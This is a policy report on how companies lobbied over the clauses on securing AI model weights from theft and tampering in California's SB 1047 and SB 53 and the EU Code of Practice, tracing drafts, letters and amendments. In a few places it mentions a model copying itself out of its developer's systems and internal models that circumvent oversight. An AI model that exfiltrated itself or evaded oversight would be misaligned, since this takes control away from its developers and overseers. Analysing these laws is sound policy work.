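# Industry lobbying on AI security requirements in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

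## The three texts and how companies could influence them

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, written in 2024 and 2025, address the risks of the most capable AI models. Each contains provisions on how frontier developers, the companies that train such models, should protect them from theft and tampering. The California legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 is state law. The Code is a voluntary document, written by independent experts, that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies and trade associations lobbied on all three texts, through channels that differ considerably between California and the EU.

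### What there is to steal

The security clauses mainly concern a model's weights, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help turn inputs into outputs. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of these numbers, and once training ends, they determine how the model answers any input.

The case for guarding the weights, rather than the training data or the source code, is that they cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that producing them takes enormous computing power, data and engineering. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments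 of words). A thief who has the weights avoids nearly all of the training expense and needs only some computers and the model's architecture (the design of its structure), which it may be possible to infer from the weights. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for abuse and block users, but it cannot do this for a copy on someone else's machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* counts at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that ranked among the best of its time, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

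None of this applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to RAND, securing particular copies has no value once a developer has published the weights.

To protect a model's weights, a developer starts by keeping them in a few central places, encrypting them in storage and in transit, logging every access, and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Stricter regimes require several people to approve a sensitive action, or give researchers a software interface through which they can use the model but not copy the file. Because frontier models take up terabytes, a developer can also slow theft with hardware that limits how fast data leaves the system. At one megabyte per second, copying out a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. Confidential computing protects the weights even while processors work with them. RAND's experts agreed that it was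 promising but considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

Closing one route does little if others stay open. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to get at weights, among them unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees and armed break-ins. They then asked what it would take to stop attackers of increasing ability, drawing on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, and arrived at five security levels:

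- **SL1** should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack thousands of targets at random.
- **SL2** should stop professional hackers who look for easy openings and spend only moderate effort on any one target.
- **SL3** should stop organised cybercriminals, industrial spies and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** should stop the ordinary operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
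- **SL5** should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. The SL3 benchmark has two independent layers of security, the SL4 benchmark four and the SL5 benchmark eight. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether access to weights must be limited to a few dozen people and whether limits on output speed can work without severely impairing legitimate use.

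RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams and said they were not meant as a compliance regime. They cover only theft, so they exclude sabotage that alters a model without copying it, whereas the Californian and European texts also address tampering. The scale is still in use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on its highest level and draws on US government standards for classified facilities, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to research know-how, which can leak through conversation.

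The scale helps readers of a legal text work out which attacker a company must be ready for. SB 1047 mentioned "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled and well-resourced adversaries who establish themselves inside an organisation's systems. RAND uses the same term for attackers such as states. Withstanding them costs far more than keeping out opportunists, so a lobbyist who gets the named attacker changed also changes the cost of complying.

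### Three texts of different legal force

**SB 1047.** Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act on 7 February 2024. In its final form it applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million, and those that a developer made by adapting a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but could not have lowered the $100 million threshold. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis, described the models in question as so advanced that none was yet known to exist. Among other duties, developers would have had to put cybersecurity protections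 in place before training began and write a safety and security protocol for managing the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued over violations. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting, in a message quoted by IAPP, that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

**SB 53.** After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 became the basis for Wiener's next bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047, with transparency as its main tool. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) summarises as companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and that had, with their affiliates,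 over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk and must cover the security of unreleased weights. Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model. Civil penalties reach $1 million per violation. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

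**The Code.** The AI Act, an EU regulation, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them. Digital Policy Alert traces the Code's cybersecurity measures to Article 55(1)(d) of the Act. The Code describes one way to meet such duties. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it creates no binding obligations of its own, so a provider that declines to sign is still bound by the Act and must show compliance by other means. The Code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The experts who chaired the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the safety and security chapter, according to their statement at the start of the Future of Life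 Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The Code went through three drafts, missed its May deadline and came out on 10 July 2025. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August. Enforcement was to follow a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a reprint of the Commission's announcement.

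BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) record every printed version of the two California bills. Comparing these histories with the European drafts shows that the three efforts followed one another closely. The Code's opening meeting, for example, took place the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

| Date | Text | Draft or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill |
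| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 20 June 2024 | SB 1047 | New version after the Assembly privacy committee's hearing |
| 15 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Bill goes to the Assembly floor with major amendments, in print on 19 August |
| 28–29 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly passes it, 48–16; Senate agrees, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes it |
| 30 September 2024 | Code | Opening plenary, online |
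| November 2024 | Code | First draft |
| December 2024 | Code | Second draft |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| March 2025 | Code | Third draft; comments close on 30 March |
| 28 May 2025 | SB 53 | Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| 10 July 2025 | Code | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | Code | Commission and member states judge it adequate; first signatories |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 | Last amendments |
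| 12–13 September 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly passes it, 59–7; Senate agrees, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | Most provisions take effect |

### Channels in Sacramento

A company that wants to change a California bill usually starts with a letter to the bill's author or to the committee that will hear it. The letter states a formal position, which can be support, opposition, "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". The last two tie the group's stance to a list of changes. Committee staff then write an analysis of the bill that records these positions. The analysis for SB 1047's June 2024 hearing lists the bill's sponsors, meaning the outside groups that backed it, and its opponents, including the business associations California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

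Lobbyists can speak publicly at hearings, but only briefly. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists 55 minutes on the bill in the Assembly's privacy committee and 42 in its judiciary committee. The Assembly's floor debate took 15 minutes, and the Senate's last one took two. Most of the bargaining happens around these sessions, because a committee can include amendments in its approval and the bill's author can offer changes beforehand. According to the June analysis, Wiener had already committed to further talks with the committee on enforcement and whistleblower protection. SB 1047 went through ten amended versions after its introduction, and SB 53 went through seven.

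Appropriations committees, which weigh what a bill would cost the state, deserve particular attention because they place many bills on a "suspense file" and later release them, often changed, or let them die. SB 53 went onto this file in both houses and came off it amended both times. SB 1047's largest late revision also came when it left the Assembly's appropriations committee, on 15 August 2024. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, writes that Wiener made those changes in response to industry advice, and Tech Policy Press places them after "industry engagement". Both accounts support a general link between lobbying and the revision, but neither identifies who requested which clause. Finding that out requires comparing letters with successive versions of the bill.

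Companies had a week to object to the final wording of SB 53 before the Assembly passed it, because the bill was amended near the end of the session. The amendments of 5 September 2025 gave the bill its final shape, according to the Senate's floor analysis, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025). The Assembly then suspended some of its rules, sent the bill back to the privacy committee for a vote on 11 September, and passed it the next day.

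After the legislature passes a bill, the governor can sign or veto it but cannot rewrite it. In 2024 he had until 30 September to decide on bills passed before the start of that month, according to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce. SB 1047's opponents and supporters had about a month to lobby him. A veto is hard to override because it takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had received 48. Appeals to a governor also leave less of a public record than committee letters do, unless the sender publishes them.

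### Channels in Brussels

Companies that wanted to change the Code had to persuade independent experts rather than legislators. The European AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees the rules for general-purpose models, appointed these experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024) opened the process to model providers, firms that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders and academics. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

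Written surveys were the broadest channel. The AI Office circulated a questionnaire before any draft existed. COMMUNIA, an association that works on copyright, published a copy with its answers, which includes a section on technical risk mitigation and an option to upload one further document. Each draft then received a round of comments. The European Commission reports that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft.

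The participants also met in four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three that produced what became the safety and security chapter. Members could speak, question the chairs and answer polls. A company concerned about the security of model weights had to raise it in those three groups, which were also debating how to identify and measure risk.

Model providers had another channel, their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and the European Commission lists it, along with the public consultation, as a basis for the first draft. The workshops ran under Chatham House rules, which allow participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The AI Office circulated high-level minutes to the plenary, as the European Commission had promised. Such minutes can show that a point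 came up but not which company raised it, so influence is harder to trace than in Sacramento, where letters were signed. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports complaints from members of the European Parliament that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had no say on its late changes.

A company could bypass the chairs by sending a position paper to a national ministry and hoping that its officials would argue for its position on the AI Board, where member states are represented. The Board discussed the first draft in November 2024 and later had to judge, together with the Commission, whether the finished Code was adequate. The chairs also held separate workshops for member states' representatives.

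Finally, companies could put pressure on the Commission by withholding their signatures, since a voluntary code without signatories would have embarrassed it. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories less paperwork, more predictability, and enforcement focused on whether they keep to the Code. A provider may leave out a chapter, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that it then loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers. By 1 August 2025 some 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported; Meta had refused. The signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently.

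## SB 1047's duty to protect models from theft and tampering

SB 1047 required a developer to secure a covered model before starting to train it. This duty was in section 22603(b)(1) of Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and in section 22603(a)(1) of the version that both houses passed. Legislators rewrote much of its wording between the two versions. Some changes made the duty lighter and others extended it to more models, but the attackers that a developer had to prepare for stayed the same throughout.

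### The clause from February to August

In both versions, the duty required "administrative, technical, and physical" cybersecurity protections, which would include rules for staff, secure software and guarded buildings. It also specified what the protections were for, how strong they had to be and which attackers they had to address.

| Part of the duty | Introduced, 7 February 2024 | Passed, 28–29 August 2024 | Date of change |
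|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Covered models without a "positive safety determination" | Every covered model | 20 June |
| Copies covered | The model itself | The model and all derivatives "controlled by the developer" | 20 June |
| Acts to prevent | Unauthorised access, misuse, "unsafe modification" | Unauthorised access, misuse, "unsafe post-training modifications" | 20 June |
| Losses named | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of the weights | None | 20 June |
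| Quality of protections | "Appropriate in light of the risks" | "Reasonable" and "appropriate in light of the risks" | 3 July or 19 August |
| Attackers named | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | The same | None |

Most of the dates come from comparing two texts written two weeks apart. The 5 June version in the California Legislature's records still has the wording on theft and the narrower coverage. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed for its 18 June hearing has neither, and the Assembly amended the bill on 20 June, after that hearing.

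The word "reasonable" was probably added on 3 July or 19 August. The committee's June text lacks it, and the 22 August version in the California Legislature's records has it. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists Assembly amendments on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, but the legal blog network LexBlog reported that the 22 August changes appeared to concern only the membership of the Board of Frontier Models, a supervisory body that the bill would have created. The date matters for claims about influence because Anthropic wrote to the legislature on 23 July. If the word was added on 3 July, it cannot be a response to that letter.

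### More models, fewer examples

The change in which models the duty covered had the largest practical effect of all these changes. In February a developer could avoid the security duty by making a positive safety determination, a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer could make this finding if the model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities. It could also make the finding after training and testing, which ended the security duty. By 5 June the drafters had renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, a standard the bill distinguished from full or practical certainty. The committee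 then abolished the exemption.

CalChamber, which opposed SB 1047, complained that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for an exemption before training it, although only training and testing could show whether it did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint at length in the case for abolishing the exemption. The committee added that a bill treating models above a certain size as inherently risky had little reason to exempt some of them. Abolishing the exemption resolved CalChamber's complaint, but it also removed the only way for a developer of a covered model to avoid the security duty.

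A request like this one counts as adopted if the passed bill did what the company or association asked, partly adopted if it did some of it, and not adopted if it did none. It counts as unclear if the request was too general to check, or if the bill's wording moved toward the request but no document connects the two. CalChamber's complaint was partly adopted because the committee removed the contradiction by extending the duty.

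The committee also closed a gap in the bill's coverage of copies. The February definitions counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a "derivative model", and most of the bill's duties applied only to the original. The committee pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unaltered to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. This would have seriously weakened weight security, because a thief could get the weights from any copy. The June text extended the duty to protect models to copies and modified versions, but only those the developer controlled.

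The committee cut the words about theft in the same round of amendments and gave no specific reason. It described its smaller edits only as clarifying the bill's scope and requirements, and none of the letters it quoted asked for the cut. Removing the words weakened the duty less than it appears to, because the February sentence used "including" to introduce them as examples of a broader duty to prevent unauthorised access and misuse, and an outsider who steals weights needs unauthorised access. The definition of an advanced persistent threat also still referred to "exfiltrating information".

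The cut matters more when nobody breaks in. An engineer with legitimate access who sells a copy of the weights to a rival has arguably misused the model, so the passed clause would still have applied. An engineer who uploads the weights to a public website by mistake has done nothing the clause was meant to prevent. It is also unclear whether the clause would have covered a model that copied itself out of the company's systems, which is presumably what the drafters meant by "escape". The bill's separate duty to take reasonable care in implementing other appropriate measures might have covered these cases. Oddly, the bill kept theft, inadvertent release and escape in its definition of a safety incident, so a developer would have had to report such a loss if it raised the risk of catastrophic harm.

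For tampering, the version passed by the California Legislature used the term "post-training modification", defined as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including further training, access to new tools or the removal of safeguards. The February definition applied only to changes made after training was complete. The passed version omitted that condition, so despite its name the term could arguably cover an attacker's changes to a model during training.

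Two neighbouring provisions also affected how demanding the security clause was. The February bill required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the federal standards institute NIST and from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practice. From June, developers only had to consider such guidance. The February bill also prohibited developers from training a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Because "someone" would have included a thief, this prohibition and the security clause together could have barred a company from training a dangerous model that it could not protect. The committee replaced the prohibition with a duty to take other reasonable measures against such risks.

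### Supporters and opponents

By the June hearing, 39 organisations had registered support for SB 1047 and 19 had registered opposition. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project. Other supporters included the state council of the service workers' union SEIU, AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, and several start-ups. The digital rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy would support the bill if it was amended. The software association BSA and California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless it was amended.

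The opponents included technology associations such as TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. They also included the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, whose members were unlikely to train a covered model. This suggests a general business coalition rather than a group with technical concerns about securing weights. None of the best-known AI developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, registered a position of its own for that hearing, and neither did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The list does not cover what they told Wiener privately or wrote later in the summer.

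Supporters mainly stressed the scale of the danger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned of risks to citizens and to national security if California did not act. A coalition that included The Future Society presented the bill as building on voluntary commitments that companies had already made to the White House. The committee agreed with the supporters and called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and largely matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

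CalChamber, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements vague, impractical and possibly infeasible. It objected to potential criminal liability and to holding developers responsible for harm that other people did with their models. It also argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message three months later. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would protect the largest incumbents from competition because it treated models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones.

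The passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted from the two associations deal with the exemption, shutdown, liability, research and competition, and contain no objection to the cybersecurity clause. The committee printed only extracts, so either association may have raised the clause elsewhere in its letter. CalChamber's charge of infeasibility was against the bill in general, though it could in principle cover the clause. It is unclear whether the charge had any effect, because nothing connects it to the later insertion of "reasonable".

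### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic wrote a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic (2024) endorsed what it called the bill's "safety core", by which it meant that frontier developers should have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and considered having one a reasonable burden for any company able to afford a covered model.

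Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders before any damage has occurred. The July bill set standards for protocols and let the state sue a company whose protocol did not meet them, even if nobody had suffered harm. Anthropic considered this premature because researchers were still working out best practice. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic also thought that state agencies with no experience building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

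Anthropic therefore proposed that companies should have to write and publish a protocol, but that the state should not prescribe its content. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm, even if someone else had used the model to cause it.

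Anthropic's letter does not mention the cybersecurity clause, but its proposal would have removed most of the clause's force. The clause required companies to have protections of a certain quality. Under the proposal, each company would have decided for itself how well to guard its model weights, and a company that promised little and kept its promise would have faced little risk of state enforcement until a catastrophe occurred or was imminent.

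Anthropic's reasoning applies less well to security than to testing models for dangerous behaviour. Cybersecurity is an older discipline with published standards, and the bill already referred developers to NIST. Anthropic itself assumed such standards existed when it asked that courts be able to order a company to keep a few copies of its weights under "a high security standard consistent with best practices" instead of deleting them all. Its argument is stronger for defences against the most capable attackers, because RAND's experts had disagreed about which measures work against them.

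Liability after the fact also gives developers only a weak incentive to prevent theft in particular. A state that steals a model may keep quiet about it for years, and if a catastrophe follows, someone would have to trace it to the stolen copy and then to a flaw in the developer's protocol. A developer has commercial reasons to guard a model that cost over $100 million to make, but these reflect its own losses, not the harm a thief could do to others. Anthropic conceded the general point in its letter, writing that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

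### The August amendments

The appropriations committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and released it with amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. Anthropic had proposed fifteen changes, six major and nine minor. The table compares them with the text that passed.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or broken protocols, false statements and imminent risk | Penalties on developers mostly depend on harm or imminent risk, but courts can issue orders earlier | Partly adopted |
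| Let the quality of the protocol count in judging "reasonable care" | Quality, implementation and comparison with other developers all count | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division abolished; another state agency takes over some of its powers | Partly adopted |
| Drop the rule on uniform pricing | Dropped | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Kept | Not adopted |
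| Narrow whistleblower protection to protocols | Also covers other breaches and dangerous models | Not adopted |
| Expect less exact, reproducible test plans | Replication details move from the protocol to test records, "as and when reasonably possible" | Partly adopted |
| Allow outside testing before the safety assessment | "Reasonable evaluation" exempt from the assessment | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Adopted |
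| Exclude military operations and the catch-all from "critical harm" | Neither excluded, though duties yield to conflicting federal contracts | Not adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years | Required, with access for the Attorney General | Adopted |
| Drop contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept | Not adopted |
| Treat an adapted model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million plus a computing threshold | Partly adopted |
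| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage | Neither remedy named | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept | Not adopted |

Each label applies to five of the fifteen requests. This count is not weighted by importance, but it is consistent with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024).

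The timing supports the view that the letter had some effect. Anthropic was commenting on the bill as amended on 3 July. If it asked legislators to remove a provision and the passed bill lacks it, they must have removed it after the letter, almost certainly on 19 August. Amodei claimed that many of Anthropic's amendments had been successful, but he was speaking for the company that requested them, and others wanted some of the same changes. CalChamber had already objected to criminal liability by June. The idea of judging a developer by the quality of its protocol also predated the letter. The June text already required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions that took into account how rigorous a protocol was and how it compared with those of other developers. Anthropic's request moved the idea into the law itself.

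Legislators did not apply Anthropic's central request, that the state should not prescribe what companies do, to the cybersecurity clause. The clause remained a duty separate from the protocol. Developers also had to describe in the protocol how they would meet that duty, and to publish the description with redactions for public safety and trade secrets. Amodei told Newsom that the bill required companies to have some protocol "whose details are up to them", but the text required a protocol to specify a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown and the developer's plan for meeting its other duties. The new factors for judging reasonable care did not clearly extend to the clause, because legislators attached them to duties of "reasonable care" and the clause required "reasonable" protections, though a court might have applied them anyway.

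Amodei thought the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He still worried that auditors would measure compliance with every requirement in the bill, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce all of it before any harm had occurred. Both powers would have covered the security duty, but he did not single it out as a problem, and he wrote that the amended bill would likely be a feasible burden for companies like Anthropic. He also said that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once best practice was better established.

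### State attackers

One could object that no private company can keep out a major power's intelligence service, and that the law should not punish a company for failing to do so. RAND's judgement that SL5 was unachievable in 2024 supports this objection. CalChamber made a similar complaint about infeasible requirements, but did not direct it at this clause in the passages the Assembly committee quoted.

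As worded, the clause required a developer to implement protections, and "to prevent unauthorized access" described their purpose. It did not require the developer to stop every such attack, although the objection assumes it did. A successful theft would have been evidence that the protections were inadequate, but not a breach in itself. The mention of advanced persistent threats comes right after the phrase about risks associated with the model, so the natural reading is that state-level attackers were among the risks a developer had to consider when choosing its protections. Even if that mention instead described the intruders to be kept out, the protections had only to be reasonable and appropriate.

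The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat also didn't mention states. It covered any skilled and well-resourced adversary that combined routes such as cyberattacks, physical intrusion and deception, which describes the attackers in RAND's security level SL4 as well as those in SL5. A developer could have argued that reasonable protections meant a level it could build.

The objection has more force against the February text, which lacked the word "reasonable" and so made the strength of the protections depend only on the model's risks. For a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, the appropriate protections might have been beyond what any company could achieve. The same draft required developers to implement all covered guidance and to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained. A company that read these requirements literally might have concluded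 that it could not train the model at all. Some supporters would have welcomed that result, because they thought nobody should build a dangerous model that cannot be protected from theft. By August, the requirement to refrain from training was gone, developers had to consider guidance rather than implement it, and a court could weigh cost and feasibility.

Only the objection's concern about uncertainty holds up. The clause did not list measures, set a security level or include a safe harbour, which is a rule that treats a company as compliant if it takes specified steps. A developer also had to choose its protections before training, when it could only estimate how dangerous the model would be. After a theft, the protections would look inadequate, and a judge would have to decide with hindsight what had been reasonable months or years earlier. Industry guidance would have helped, but RAND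 had warned against using its security levels as a compliance regime. More specific rules would have been more predictable, but Anthropic wanted the state to avoid them.

Removing the reference to advanced persistent threats would also have had a drawback, because a developer could then have argued that protections against ordinary criminals were reasonable since many companies have nothing better. A model that costs over $100 million to train is an attractive target for the groups the definition describes, and the reference made those groups difficult to ignore. Its removal was not among the fifteen changes to the bill that Anthropic requested. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to decide how much protection against advanced persistent threats was reasonable.

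## SB 53's shift from a security duty to published security practices

SB 53 lets each company decide how much to protect its model weights against theft, so no court has to work out how much protection is reasonable. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by "internal or external parties". This clause is section 22757.12(a)(7) in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the signed law. The law contains no other rule on how to guard weights.

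### What a developer has to do

SB 53 requires a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" each topic. For weight security, the description could be several pages on encryption, staff access and monitoring, or a single paragraph. The California Legislature's committee analysis of 11 September 2025 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

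The company must then publish the framework prominently on its website. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years.

A company must implement and comply with its framework, so the security practices it describes there are binding. It faces civil penalties for breaking the framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about following it, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. When it deploys a new frontier model, its transparency report must also summarise the steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. The whistleblower rules cover employees who manage the risk of critical safety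 incidents, which include some thefts of model weights. A security engineer who tells the Attorney General that the company is ignoring its published practices may therefore have legal protection, but outside testers do not.

Suppose one company writes that its defences should withstand foreign intelligence services and that it protects its weights with four independent layers of security, as in RAND's SL4 benchmark. Another writes that it encrypts its weights and gives access only to staff who need it. Both descriptions satisfy the clause. If both companies actually have two layers of security, only the first has broken the law, because it has fewer layers than it published.

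Unlike SB 1047, the clause therefore does not require reasonable protections or name an attacker. The duty also starts later, because SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model. SB 53 comes closest to a standard of care in its opening findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. These findings explain why legislators passed the law, but they do not create duties.

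This design encourages cautious drafting. A company's lawyers will prefer promises that nobody can show it has broken, and a statement that it follows good industry practice is hard to enforce. Redaction worsens this problem more for weight security than for most of the other topics, because a company has good reason to hide the details of its defences from attackers. Most people whom a stolen model might harm are not the developer's customers, so they have little influence over what it promises.

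Publication still makes it harder for a developer to weaken its commitments unnoticed. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval to drop a commitment that has become expensive. Anthropic argued, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly floor analysis, that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The clause does not prevent such cuts, but it makes them visible.

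### Which weights and which threats

The word "unreleased" could describe weights that a developer has not made public, including those of a commercial model that customers can use only through the developer's own service. It could also describe models that are still in-house, in which case the clause would not cover the weights of any commercial model on sale. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party but does not define "release". Its rules on transparency reports require a model's "release date", which seems to mean the date of deployment and gives the second reading some support. The first reading fits the clause's purpose much better, since a thief gains at least as much from a commercially successful model as from one still in-house. A company that wanted to describe as little as possible could still argue for the second.

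SB 53's clause covers modification and transfer of model weights but not access to them. Committee staff obscured this distinction in September when they summarised the clause as protecting weights from "unauthorized access or modification". The clause would not cover an intruder who runs a model inside the company's network without copying or changing it. SB 1047's duty would have applied because it covered unauthorised access and misuse.

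SB 53 may go further than SB 1047 on leaks by employees. An engineer who mistakenly uploads the weights to a public website is an internal party who has transferred them without authorisation, so a developer has to describe its practices against such a leak. SB 1047's final wording arguably missed this case. It is less clear whether the same requirement covers a model that copies itself out of the company's systems, because a model probably isn't a "party". SB 53's tenth topic, on risks from a developer's internal use of its models, covers models that circumvent oversight.

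### The clause from July to September

SB 53 contained nothing on weight security for its first six months. During that time it dealt mainly with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version unanimously in May 2025. Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July. Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, presented them as new provisions that drew on the recommendations of the governor's working group. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported the change the next day, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the group's final report may have given Wiener the green light.

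The 8 July version already had "unreleased" and "internal or external parties", according to the California Legislature's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, so neither phrase was a concession that opponents won during the summer. Someone may have suggested them to Wiener before July, but the letters that legislative staff quoted in September contain no request for either one. "Unreleased" also has an obvious explanation other than lobbying, since a developer cannot usefully secure copies of weights it has published. Other parts of the clause did change.

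| Part of the duty | 8 July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those that have used over 10^26 operations to train a model | The same, but only with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models | Foundation models, except those the company explains it has excluded | Frontier models |
| Detail | "In specific detail" | How the company "approaches" the topic |
| Security practices | Cybersecurity in general, and the security of unreleased weights | The security of unreleased weights |
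| Threats to weights | Unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties | The same |
| Force | Write, implement and publish | Write, implement, comply with and publish |
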